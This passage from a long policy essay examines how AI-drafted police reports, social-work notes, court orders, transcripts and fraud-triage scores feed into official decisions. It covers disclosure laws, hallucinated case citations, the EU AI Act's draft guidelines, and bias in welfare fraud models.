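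Deleting the drafts also prevents the kind of research that hospitals have done on AI scribes. In the Davis pilot, researchers could count how many of the AI's words doctors changed because they had both the draft and the final note. A police chief who uses Draft One can't do this, since EFF found that Axon's logs show when an officer requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but not what the officer changed. Axon also told one department that a bug had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

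Some departments can't tell which reports involved AI. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure in each report, so it could search for the words "draft one" and find more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Lafayette's police had no such requirement and told EFF they couldn't produce a list. But Axon tracks this information internally and exported it for a Colorado department that asked.

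Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want an officer to testify, "The AI wrote that, I didn't." Axon says officers must review the text and take responsibility for it, which makes them accountable in principle. But if an officer does blame the AI for a false statement, nobody can check whether the AI wrote it without the AI's first draft.

### Prosecutors and judges who distrust AI drafts

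The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has told police that it won't accept narratives written with AI assistance, though it said in its memo that it hoped such reports would become reliable in the near future. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a brief for other prosecutors, presents a case study from the office. Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, has warned police chiefs that AI errors could jeopardize cases and is working on a policy, according to Daily Press. A small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports (Jones, 2026, *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*).

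A prosecutor's refusal to accept police reports written with AI works only if police disclose that they used it. It also gives up any accuracy the tools might add. But it puts pressure on vendors, since a department has little use for a report its prosecutor won't accept.

Officers can also write reports with a general chatbot instead of police software. In a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago, the federal judge Sara Ellis described body-camera video of an agent giving ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asking it to write a report. Ellis wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the video. This is worse than using Draft One, because a chatbot given one sentence about an encounter has to invent most of a detailed narrative. But the opinion doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused any particular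 error, and the agents had their own reasons to describe their use of force favorably.

A year later, an AI disclosure led an Arizona judge to question a police report. A state trooper had arrested a man for drunk driving on 29 October 2026, and the report ended with a notice that an AI tool called Truleo had assisted with it. The trooper reported that the man had driven at 100 miles per hour, smelled of alcohol, had open containers in the car and showed all six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. Judge Daniel Fenzel said he couldn't tell whether AI had written some or all of the allegations, so he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time". He released the man but did not dismiss the case, according to WKJC's *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report*.

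The smell of alcohol shows why the origin of a sentence matters. A camera can't record a smell, so the trooper presumably mentioned it aloud or added it to the report. But a model could also have supplied it because drunk-driving reports usually include it, and the judge couldn't rule that out from the notice. The notice stated that the content reflected the officer's own observations. A representative of the trooper's department said that troopers must check drafts against body-camera footage and that a supervisor must review each report. If they did, the report should be about as reliable as one typed by hand. But the judge couldn't verify this, and automation bias is a good reason not to assume that the checking was thorough.

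Unless the law requires disclosure, the ruling may unfortunately discourage police from disclosing their use of AI. If the trooper had used AI and left out the notice, the same allegations would probably have been enough to hold the man.

The judge's objection could also apply to many other cases. *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026) reports that a court official cited the lack of information about AI's role in a second case, a domestic violence arrest in the town of Gilbert. The county's prosecutors responded by proposing wording for police to use in AI disclosures. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that they emailed it to police. Better wording would help if it identified what the AI contributed, but a longer assurance that the officer had reviewed everything would not resolve the judge's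 objection.

### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police report written wholly or partly by AI must name the program and state prominently that AI was used. The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One couldn't comply as Axon had designed it.

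The first draft would let a defense lawyer see whether the teenager's "he confirmed" came from the AI. But the law doesn't require police to attach the draft to the report, so a judge at an early hearing might see only the notice and the signature, as in Arizona. The defendant may already have pleaded guilty by the time the defense obtains the draft.

The law has other limits. It defines the "first draft" as the initial text produced solely by AI, so an officer who generates three versions and uses the third may have to keep only the first. It also states that a draft is not the officer's statement. That seems fair, since the officer hasn't yet approved the draft, but the defense may find it harder to use differences between the draft and the final report to show that the officer changed their story.

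It is also unclear whether SB 524 covers an officer who types a few facts into ChatGPT. Its definition of AI starts broadly, but then says the rules apply to systems that draft reports automatically from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The Chicago agent's method fits neither description well. (A state law like this probably wouldn't bind a federal agent in any case.)

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, is simpler. It requires a disclaimer in any police report or other law enforcement record that contains AI-generated content, and the author must certify that they reviewed the record for accuracy. Because the law covers any generative AI, it would apply to ChatGPT. But it doesn't require agencies to keep drafts, and its disclaimer is much like the Arizona notice that failed to satisfy the judge.

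A 2026 bill would have required Utah's agencies to publish which AI tools they use and how they set them up. Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) lists settings that require a minimum amount of human editing, or that insert obvious errors into a draft to test whether the officer is reading it, so the public would have learned whether an agency had switched these safeguards off. The bill exempted AI used for an "administrative task that does not materially impact a law enforcement investigation", such as checking spelling. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. The bill passed the Senate 28 to 0 but apparently not the House, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

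### AI notes in British social work

Social workers in Britain use AI scribes much as doctors do. Eighty-five local authorities use them for social care, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited by the charity CARE (2026). The Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published the main study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organization.

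Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all of the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits. Parker (2026) writes in the Institute's *Scribe and prejudice?* that social workers could spend considerably more time with the people in their care. This is a serious benefit in a service short of staff. A social worker who isn't typing may also notice more about how a child behaves during a visit.

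The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) reports that one social worker described a tool that had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never talked about suicide. The social worker caught the mistake by checking. CARE writes that such false warnings have appeared in official records, which would be worse because other professionals could act on them.

Some interviewees checked drafts in minutes, while others took up to an hour. Part of this range probably reflects the length and difficulty of the meetings, but as with doctors' notes, thorough checking can use up the time the tool saves. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that views also varied widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight.

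Interviewees also disagreed about whether to use the tools for statutory work, meaning assessments and decisions that the law requires councils to make. A lower standard could be justified for other work because a mistake in team meeting notes is less likely to affect a family. But notes from an informal visit can later become evidence in a statutory case, so setting the standard by type of meeting would give only partial protection. Social Work Today reports that the Institute's researchers want clear guidance on AI in statutory processes.

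Councils have mostly evaluated whether AI transcription tools save time, not how they affect people who receive care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute as calling these evaluations "limited and light-touch". Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* reports that money and staffing pressures are among the main reasons councils adopt the tools. Those pressures help explain the focus on time, as does the fact that hours saved are much easier to count than bad decisions.

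### How a case note reaches a child-protection decision

In England, a council must investigate if it has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. If the investigation supports the concerns, a conference of professionals who know the family, such as teachers, health workers and police officers, considers whether the child needs a protection plan. In the most serious cases, the council asks a family court for permission to take the child into care. Social workers use their case notes throughout, and often condense years of them into a chronology of important events.

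Suppose a mother tells a social worker, "I was dead on my feet and just wanted the crying to stop." The AI writes that the mother "expressed thoughts of death and not being able to go on", and the social worker, who has four more visits that day, approves the note. Eight months later, a colleague who has never met the mother prepares a chronology and writes, "March: mother suicidal." The people at the conference read the chronology but probably not the note.

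The mother can object, since parents normally see the evidence against them. But it is her word against a professional record made at the time. If the council has deleted the recording, she can't prove that the AI invented the statement, and her denial could count against her if professionals take it as a refusal to admit a problem. The first social worker might remember the conversation, but probably not the exact words.

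Errors can also keep people from getting help. If a draft leaves out a child's remark about being afraid of a stepfather, a later social worker may see no reason to investigate. The record would contain no false statement to dispute, and the child may not know that the remark is missing. In adult social care, councils use assessment notes to help decide how much support a person gets, so a note that understates someone's difficulties could deprive them of help at home.

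The people described in these records may also need them years later. According to BASW's account of the study, records help people understand important events in their lives and seek redress when things go wrong. An adult who grew up in care might read their file at 30 to find out why the council removed them from their family. A false reason in the file could mislead them even if it never changed a decision. Social workers can also face professional or legal consequences for an AI's mistakes.

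### What interviews can show about error rates

The story about suicidal ideation shows that this kind of error can happen and how one social worker caught it, but not how often it happens. The researchers did not compare a representative sample of notes with recordings. Their interviewees could report only the errors they had noticed, so a social worker who missed every invented statement would have described the tool as accurate.

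One reported case of an invented suicide risk is far too little to estimate an error rate, and it could make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. A very rare error could still affect many records, as a hypothetical calculation shows, in which only the numbers of interviewees and local authorities are real. Suppose the 39 interviewees had each used AI for 200 notes, or 7,800 in total, and exactly one note contained an invented suicide risk. If the 85 local authorities each produced 20,000 AI notes a year, the same rate would mean about 218 such notes annually. If social workers notice only a third of these errors, the true figure would be about three times as high.

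The Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) surveyed 1,179 American social workers and found AI in use across a wide range of practice settings. A survey that size can give a better idea of how social workers use AI than a smaller one can, if the respondents are reasonably typical. But it depends on what they notice and remember, so it can't measure the errors they miss.

The Institute's researchers recommend a dedicated national center to gather evidence on AI in public services. Its staff could trace errors from approved social-work notes into later chronologies and court statements, much as Sorin and Klang propose tracing errors in clinical notes. To study invented suicide risks in particular, they would need a large sample, because even 1,000 notes might not contain one.

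## Legal drafts and transcripts that reach court rulings

Lawyers use AI to research and write court filings, and judges' assistants have used it to prepare orders. A judge may adopt the text, so an AI's words can end up in the ruling.

### False citations that judges adopted

Judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders for them to sign, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). If a lawyer's draft cites an invented case, that citation can become part of the ruling when the judge signs the draft.

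This appears to have happened in Georgia, in *Shahid v. Esaam*. A woman asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have notified her of it by publication. The court refused. Its order, apparently written by her husband's lawyer, relied on two nonexistent cases. She pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Her husband's reply did not address this and cited 11 more cases that were invented or irrelevant, including one to support a request for legal fees, according to Akron Legal News (2025). FBM's *Well, It Happened* reports that the appeals court vacated the ruling.

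A San Diego man in a similar position lost his appeal in a dispute with his former partner over a dog. Her lawyer had cited two cases that did not exist. The judge relied on them in ruling against him, according to Ho (2026). His own lawyer then drafted the order for the judge to sign and included the fake citations. In March 2026, California's Court of Appeal held that he had forfeited his objection by not raising it in the trial court, as AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap* explains. The court sanctioned an attorney and added a footnote telling judges to verify the citations in proposed orders themselves.

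Other fake citations have come close to entering a ruling. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of a federal case in California, initially believed the fake citations in a brief and "almost" put them into an order. He found he couldn't verify some of them, and the law firms had to pay $31,100.

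Checking whether a case exists is usually easy. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking AI's legal work. But one of the fake San Diego citations shared its name with a real case, so a quick search for the name could have made the citation seem real. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because somebody has to read the case.

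### The Neals and Wingate orders

In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after their own staff introduced AI errors. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, was handling a lawsuit by investors who said the drug company CorMedix had misled them. A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting opinion contained invented quotations from cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025).

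Neals wrote that the intern had violated bans on AI use by both his chambers and the law school, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025). The bans had not kept AI text out of the draft, which had also not gone through the usual review. Both judges said they had since improved their review procedures, according to Reuters (2025). Neals also banned staff from using AI in research and drafting. Other judges and law professors told Bloomberg that courts would gain more by embracing the technology (Bloomberg Government, *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025).

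Judge Henry Wingate's July 2025 order had a larger effect, temporarily blocking a Mississippi law that restricted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors an appeals court later found in the order. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that weren't in it, and cited statements from four people who did not appear in the record. It also stated, without evidence, that three institutions had already canceled DEI programs because of the law.

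In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity for what sounds like a supporting task, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket" (the court's list of filings in a case). The clerk's early draft went onto the public record by mistake, before the several levels of review that Wingate's chambers normally require. That review includes an AI citation-checking tool, whose work the clerks verify.

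Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. Printing the cases should expose any that were invented, but it won't expose an invented plaintiff or witness, so the second clerk will also have to compare the draft with the case file.

The missed review may not have been the only problem. After the state pointed out errors, the court replaced the order with a corrected version, which still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025. Wingate also removed the original order from public view, writing that he didn't want anyone to cite it in future cases. That worry is reasonable, but the appeals court could examine the order only because the state had attached a copy to a later filing.

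### Did the errors change the Mississippi ruling?

Wingate's court called the errors "clerical". Wingate later explained that this meant a failure to confirm certain information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning or the result. Some of the errors fit that description, since a wrong list of plaintiffs doesn't necessarily affect whether a law is constitutional. But the claim about canceled programs concerned the harm the law was already doing, and courts usually consider harm when deciding whether to block a law before trial.

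At the appeal hearing, a judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. This is close to the EU's question of whether an output materially influences a decision. It was hard to answer even with the order, the corrected version and an explanation from the judge who issued it.

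On 22 October 2026, the appeals court threw out the later injunction against the law and reassigned the case from Judge Henry Wingate to a different judge. The AI errors weren't the only reason, as the court also relied on what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The opinion imposed no sanction on Wingate. The teachers, students and others who had sued lost their protection, although the AI errors came from the judge's chambers.

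In both judges' cases, the litigants found the errors, not the courts (ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*). Someone without a lawyer might not suspect that a judge's order contains a false citation, or know how to look it up.

### What Charlotin's database counts

The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) said it did not systematically track, at the national level, what judges do about AI in court filings. Counts usually come from a database run by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It contained 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

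Entries in Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* are generally decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI invented. Most concern fake citations, but some concern false quotations or misdescribed cases. The database excludes mere allegations, apart from some decisions that Charlotin includes as a judgment call.

The total therefore doesn't estimate how many court filings contain AI errors. It leaves out fake citations that nobody notices or that a judge ignores without comment. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were many more cases than he had found, according to MPR News (2025). The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Countries are hard to compare too. The United States had 1,492 of the 2,184 entries on 10 October, according to the legal software company Vaquill, but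 American court records are also easier to find.

The total also doesn't measure how many rulings AI changed. Most entries involve people representing themselves, many of whom may have had weak cases anyway. Charlotin said that some lawyers win despite fake citations because they are right on the merits (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)). Orders like the one in Georgia are especially likely to be missing from the total, because a judge who doesn't notice an error can't report it in a decision. Those orders come to light only if somebody challenges them.

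The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI tools, and thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. The decline may be real, but the counts for recent quarters could still rise as he finds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, yet it had only 117 cases from the fourth quarter, so some of the added cases were presumably from earlier quarters.

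Better tools may also leave errors that are harder to notice. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better, but if a tool cites a real case for a point the case doesn't support, checking that the case exists won't reveal the error.

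AI can also affect a court case without inventing any law. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's challenge to a four-year sentence, but said that police should never prepare a witness statement this way. A judge can look up a citation but has no similar way to check whether the statement reflects what the mother said and felt.

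### Where the draft EU guidelines draw the line in courts

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret this entry in paragraphs 406 to 423 and a series of examples. The table shows how they treat several tools a court might buy.

| Tool for a court | Position in the draft | Reason |
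|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the case file | High-risk | It interprets the facts and applies the law |
| Suggests precedents by analyzing the facts | High-risk | It helps apply the law |
| Summarizes key arguments from a hearing transcript | Possibly high-risk | It processes the transcript for the judge's decision |
| Transcribes hearings | Not a listed use | It only records |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | Not a listed use | It only organizes |
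| Sorts new claims by type of law | Exempt | The task is narrow or preparatory |
| Checks a judge's draft for facts it doesn't address | Exempt | It improves finished human work |

A lawyer's tools are outside the high-risk category because a lawyer acts for a client and not on behalf of the court. A program that suggests precedents based on the facts of a case is therefore high-risk if its maker intends it for judges, but not if it is only for lawyers. This distinction makes sense because lawyers have professional duties and can face sanctions, opponents have a motive to find their mistakes, and the judge is supposed to test what both sides say.

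These protections work less well when a lawyer drafts the order. The San Diego judge signed an order drafted by one side that contained fake citations from the other, and neither side objected in time. Under the draft, a third party that analyzes case material on a court's instructions can be acting on the court's behalf. A judge who asks a lawyer to write an order arguably delegates work in this way, but paragraph 416 excludes the tools of parties and their lawyers without mentioning proposed orders. Requiring judges to check such orders, as the California footnote does, would address the problem more directly than putting every lawyer's research tool in the high-risk tier.

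The chronology example is harder to defend. Suppose a tenant writes that she reported a leak in March, but her landlord writes that he first heard about it in May. A program that lists both claims with their sources is only organizing the evidence. If it puts "leak reported" under March, it has resolved a factual dispute, and under paragraph 422, resolving an ambiguity is a sign that a system is probably high-risk. The European Commission says that its example involves no evaluation, but it also describes the AI as reconstructing timelines across different pieces of evidence, which will often require evaluation.

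### Why hearing transcripts are outside the high-risk category

The European Commission accepts that a transcript may become evidence and that errors in it may affect fundamental rights. It still places speech-to-text outside the listed use because the software's purpose is technical recording and does not include analysis or evaluation. In a footnote, the Commission adds that such a tool does not directly affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

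Suppose a witness says, "I can't say he pushed her," and transcription software writes, "I can say he pushed her." The judge who heard the witness may remember what was said, but an appeal judge who reads only the transcript will not know it is wrong. The software may then have affected the case more than any summary could. A summary can also be easier to check, because its reader can compare it with the transcript, while checking the transcript requires a recording or somebody's memory.

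The distinction between recording and selecting still makes sense. A summarizing tool has to select the arguments that matter, which is part of a judge's job, while a transcription tool is supposed to keep everything. Human transcribers make mistakes too. These points suggest that transcription isn't judicial work, but they don't show that its errors do little harm. Because the European Commission treats transcription as outside the listed use instead of exempting it under the filter, a provider wouldn't have to register the tool or document its reasons for considering it low-risk.

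### Testing AI transcripts in Britain

A transcript of a criminal hearing in England and Wales can take weeks to prepare and cost hundreds or thousands of pounds. In April 2026, the government announced research, led by the courts service, into whether the Ministry of Justice's AI tool, Justice Transcribe, could produce transcripts faster and more cheaply. The main aim is to help victims find out exactly what was said in court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* (2026).

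The study will test whether the tool meets the "required standard", as New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) puts it, but neither article gives a figure for that standard. A common measure of transcription is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

If people speak 30,000 words in a day's hearing, an error rate of 1% means 300 errors. The measure gives a missing "um" the same weight as a missing "not", so a transcript with 300 errors could be more misleading than one with 600. A standard for courts should require separate tests for names, numbers, negatives and speaker labels. It should also require separate results for different accents and for people talking over one another, because a good average could hide poor transcripts of some witnesses.

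How accurate a transcript must be also depends on who will use it. A cheap transcript with a few small errors may be good enough for a victim who wants to understand a sentencing, but one of those errors could matter a great deal if a lawyer later uses the transcript for an appeal. As of April, who besides victims would have access to the free transcripts had not been decided.

Brett Dixon, vice president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, asked for courts to keep the audio so that people can check accuracy. This sensible request would help most if courts kept recordings for as long as anyone might rely on the transcripts. The person who disputes a transcript would also need access to the recording. The European Commission's example includes a tool that searches a transcript to find the matching point in the audio, which would let a defendant check one disputed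 answer without listening to the whole hearing.

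## Triage scores and priority lists

A triage score ranks cases by urgency or risk so that staff know which to handle first. When staff lack the time to treat every case equally, that order can determine who gets help in time, whom an agency investigates and whose file gets read in full. Scoring can still look like a supporting task because the score doesn't approve or refuse anything.

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 emergency requests waiting and can process 100 a day, in an order set by a program that scores their urgency. Staff decide every request correctly. The person at the front gets money today, while the person at the back waits two working weeks. If that person's rent is due on Friday, the right decision comes too late. They could wait much longer if new requests with higher scores keep arriving.

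Some order is unavoidable, and a good score can be fairer than first come, first served. But a ranking depends on the information that goes into it. If software had sorted the knee patient's referral letter by urgency, it could not have accounted for his breathlessness, because the scribe had left it out.

In a fraud check, being near the front of the queue is a disadvantage. An honest claimant may have to hand over bank statements while a dishonest one further down gets paid without questions.

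### How selective checks bias the next model

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people claim a benefit, and 5% of the claims in each group contain an error. The agency checks a random 30% of the claims in group A and a random 10% in group B. On average, it gets these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 50 | 50 |
| Claims checked | 300 | 100 |
| Errors found | 15 | 5 |
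| Errors missed | 35 | 45 |
| Correct claims checked | 285 | 95 |

The agency then uses its records to train a model that predicts which claims contain errors. If the agency treats every unchecked claim as correct, the error rate appears to be 1.5% in group A and 0.5% in group B, so the model learns that claims from group A are three times as likely to contain errors. Removing group membership from the data may not help, because the model can use other data that differ between the groups, such as addresses.

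Training the model only on checked claims would give the right answer here, 5% in both groups, because the agency chose claims at random within each group. But investigators usually choose claims that look suspicious, and those may not be typical of the rest.

The mistake can also sustain itself. Suppose the agency makes another 400 checks next year. If it divides them in proportion to the errors it found, group A gets 300 again and the results look the same, which the agency might take as confirmation. If it starts with the claims the model scores as riskiest, all 400 checks could go to group A. It would then find about 20 errors there and none in group B, where it checked no claims.

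The agency could find the problem by comparing errors found per check, which is 5% in both groups. To do that, it has to keep checking some claims that the model scores as low-risk.

### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Officials can also use a score to make decisions it wasn't designed for. The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. The tool rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten, based largely on criminal history. A high score can lead to more help when officials plan treatment, but it can count against the person at sentencing.

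The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered this second use in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores indicating high risk on all three of the tool's scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison.

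The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in sentencing. The judge mentioned them in ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis's two sentences included a total of six years in prison.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider COMPAS when setting the conditions of probation or finding low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. It can also be one factor, but not the deciding one, in judging whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges can't use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

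The court also required written warnings in any sentencing report that includes the scores. The warnings must explain, among other things, that Northpointe didn't develop COMPAS for sentencing, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

The limits on prison decisions are hard to follow consistently. If a low score can help someone avoid prison, a person with a high score loses that chance, so the score has affected who goes to prison. The law professor Christopher Slobogin made a similar point in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, saying that a high score makes a person much less likely to avoid prison, all else being equal. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Nobody but the judge can know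 which of these happened, and the judge may not know either.

Loomis lost his appeal. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been exactly the same without the scores, and the higher court concluded that he had given them "little or no weight". That may be true, since Loomis's crimes and record could have justified the sentence on their own. But the judge had told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community.

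### Britain's fraud model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance. Since May 2022, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending auditor. An employee then approves or declines each flagged request.

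*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the model, covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model flagged their requests and how often staff then refused the flagged requests. In the table, a figure of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that staff refused a flagged request |
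|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff agreed with those flags much less often. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups and said it would retrain it. (The ratio for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

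DWP counted the result for couples as "good" because both figures are below 1, which seems too generous. The model flagged couples almost as often as single claimants, but a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to lead to a refusal. DWP treated a smaller shortfall, for people aged 55 to 65, as a problem.

A model's flags can be equally accurate for two groups and still delay honest people in one group more often. For nationality, flags were about equally likely to lead to a refusal in both groups, but the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. They were therefore also more than twice as likely to have a request held up that staff later approved.

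The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into this and took no further action. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP showed the IMA that the model does not use nationality, or anything similar, as a risk factor. Some of the information was classified, so outsiders can't check it. The assurance also doesn't explain the higher rate, because other details of a claim may vary with nationality.

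DWP avoids some of the problems in the invented example. It sends reviewers a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so it can learn about fraud the model misses. Reviewers don't see a risk rating and aren't told that the model referred the request, which should reduce automation bias. DWP estimates that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection at finding fraudulent requests.

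The median delay for flagged requests that staff approved was one day. This is a small burden for most people, but a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for advances because they need money soon. DWP also couldn't test for differences by race or sex, because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions.

The direct savings are small too. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior civil servant, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that the model had saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year. On those figures, it leads to about one rejection for every 400 requests. It may also deter some fraud, which would not appear in the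 count of rejections.

DWP is testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, and says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These Targeted Case Reviews check whether claimants are receiving the right amount, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains.

In October 2026, an MP had asked DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what share of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) contains the written answer, which gave none of the figures and said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to an employee for review, and a case review isn't necessarily a fraud investigation. But the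 answer treats the choice of whom to review as separate from any investigation that might follow, so it doesn't cover AI's role in that choice.

A review can harm a claimant even if the payment doesn't change. A disabled woman with a history of suicidal thoughts said that DWP had "destroyed" her life by repeatedly reviewing her claim, according to Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026). AI may have played no part in selecting her for review, but her account is a reason to measure who gets reviewed and how often, as well as who loses money.

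### Amsterdam's abandoned welfare pilot

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, but it gave up after a three-month pilot. It let journalists test the model, and they published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

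Smart Check scored each application using 15 pieces of information, not including the applicant's gender or ethnic background. Applications with high scores went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

The city trained the model on past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. The training data was therefore very different from the applications the model would assess. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

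Results for the first version show why it is hard to say whether such a model is fair:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, but the model flagged non-Dutch applicants so much more often that they were still more likely to be wrongly flagged. If groups differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation, a model generally can't equalize all of these measures at once. Amsterdam chose to equalize the chance of being wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would fall evenly across groups. DWP's assessment concentrates on the other two measures, so its result for nationality looks better than it would by Amsterdam's standard.

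The city then gave more weight in training to past applications from Western applicants that had deserved investigation and to those from non-Western applicants that had not. In tests, this removed most of the gap between the two groups.

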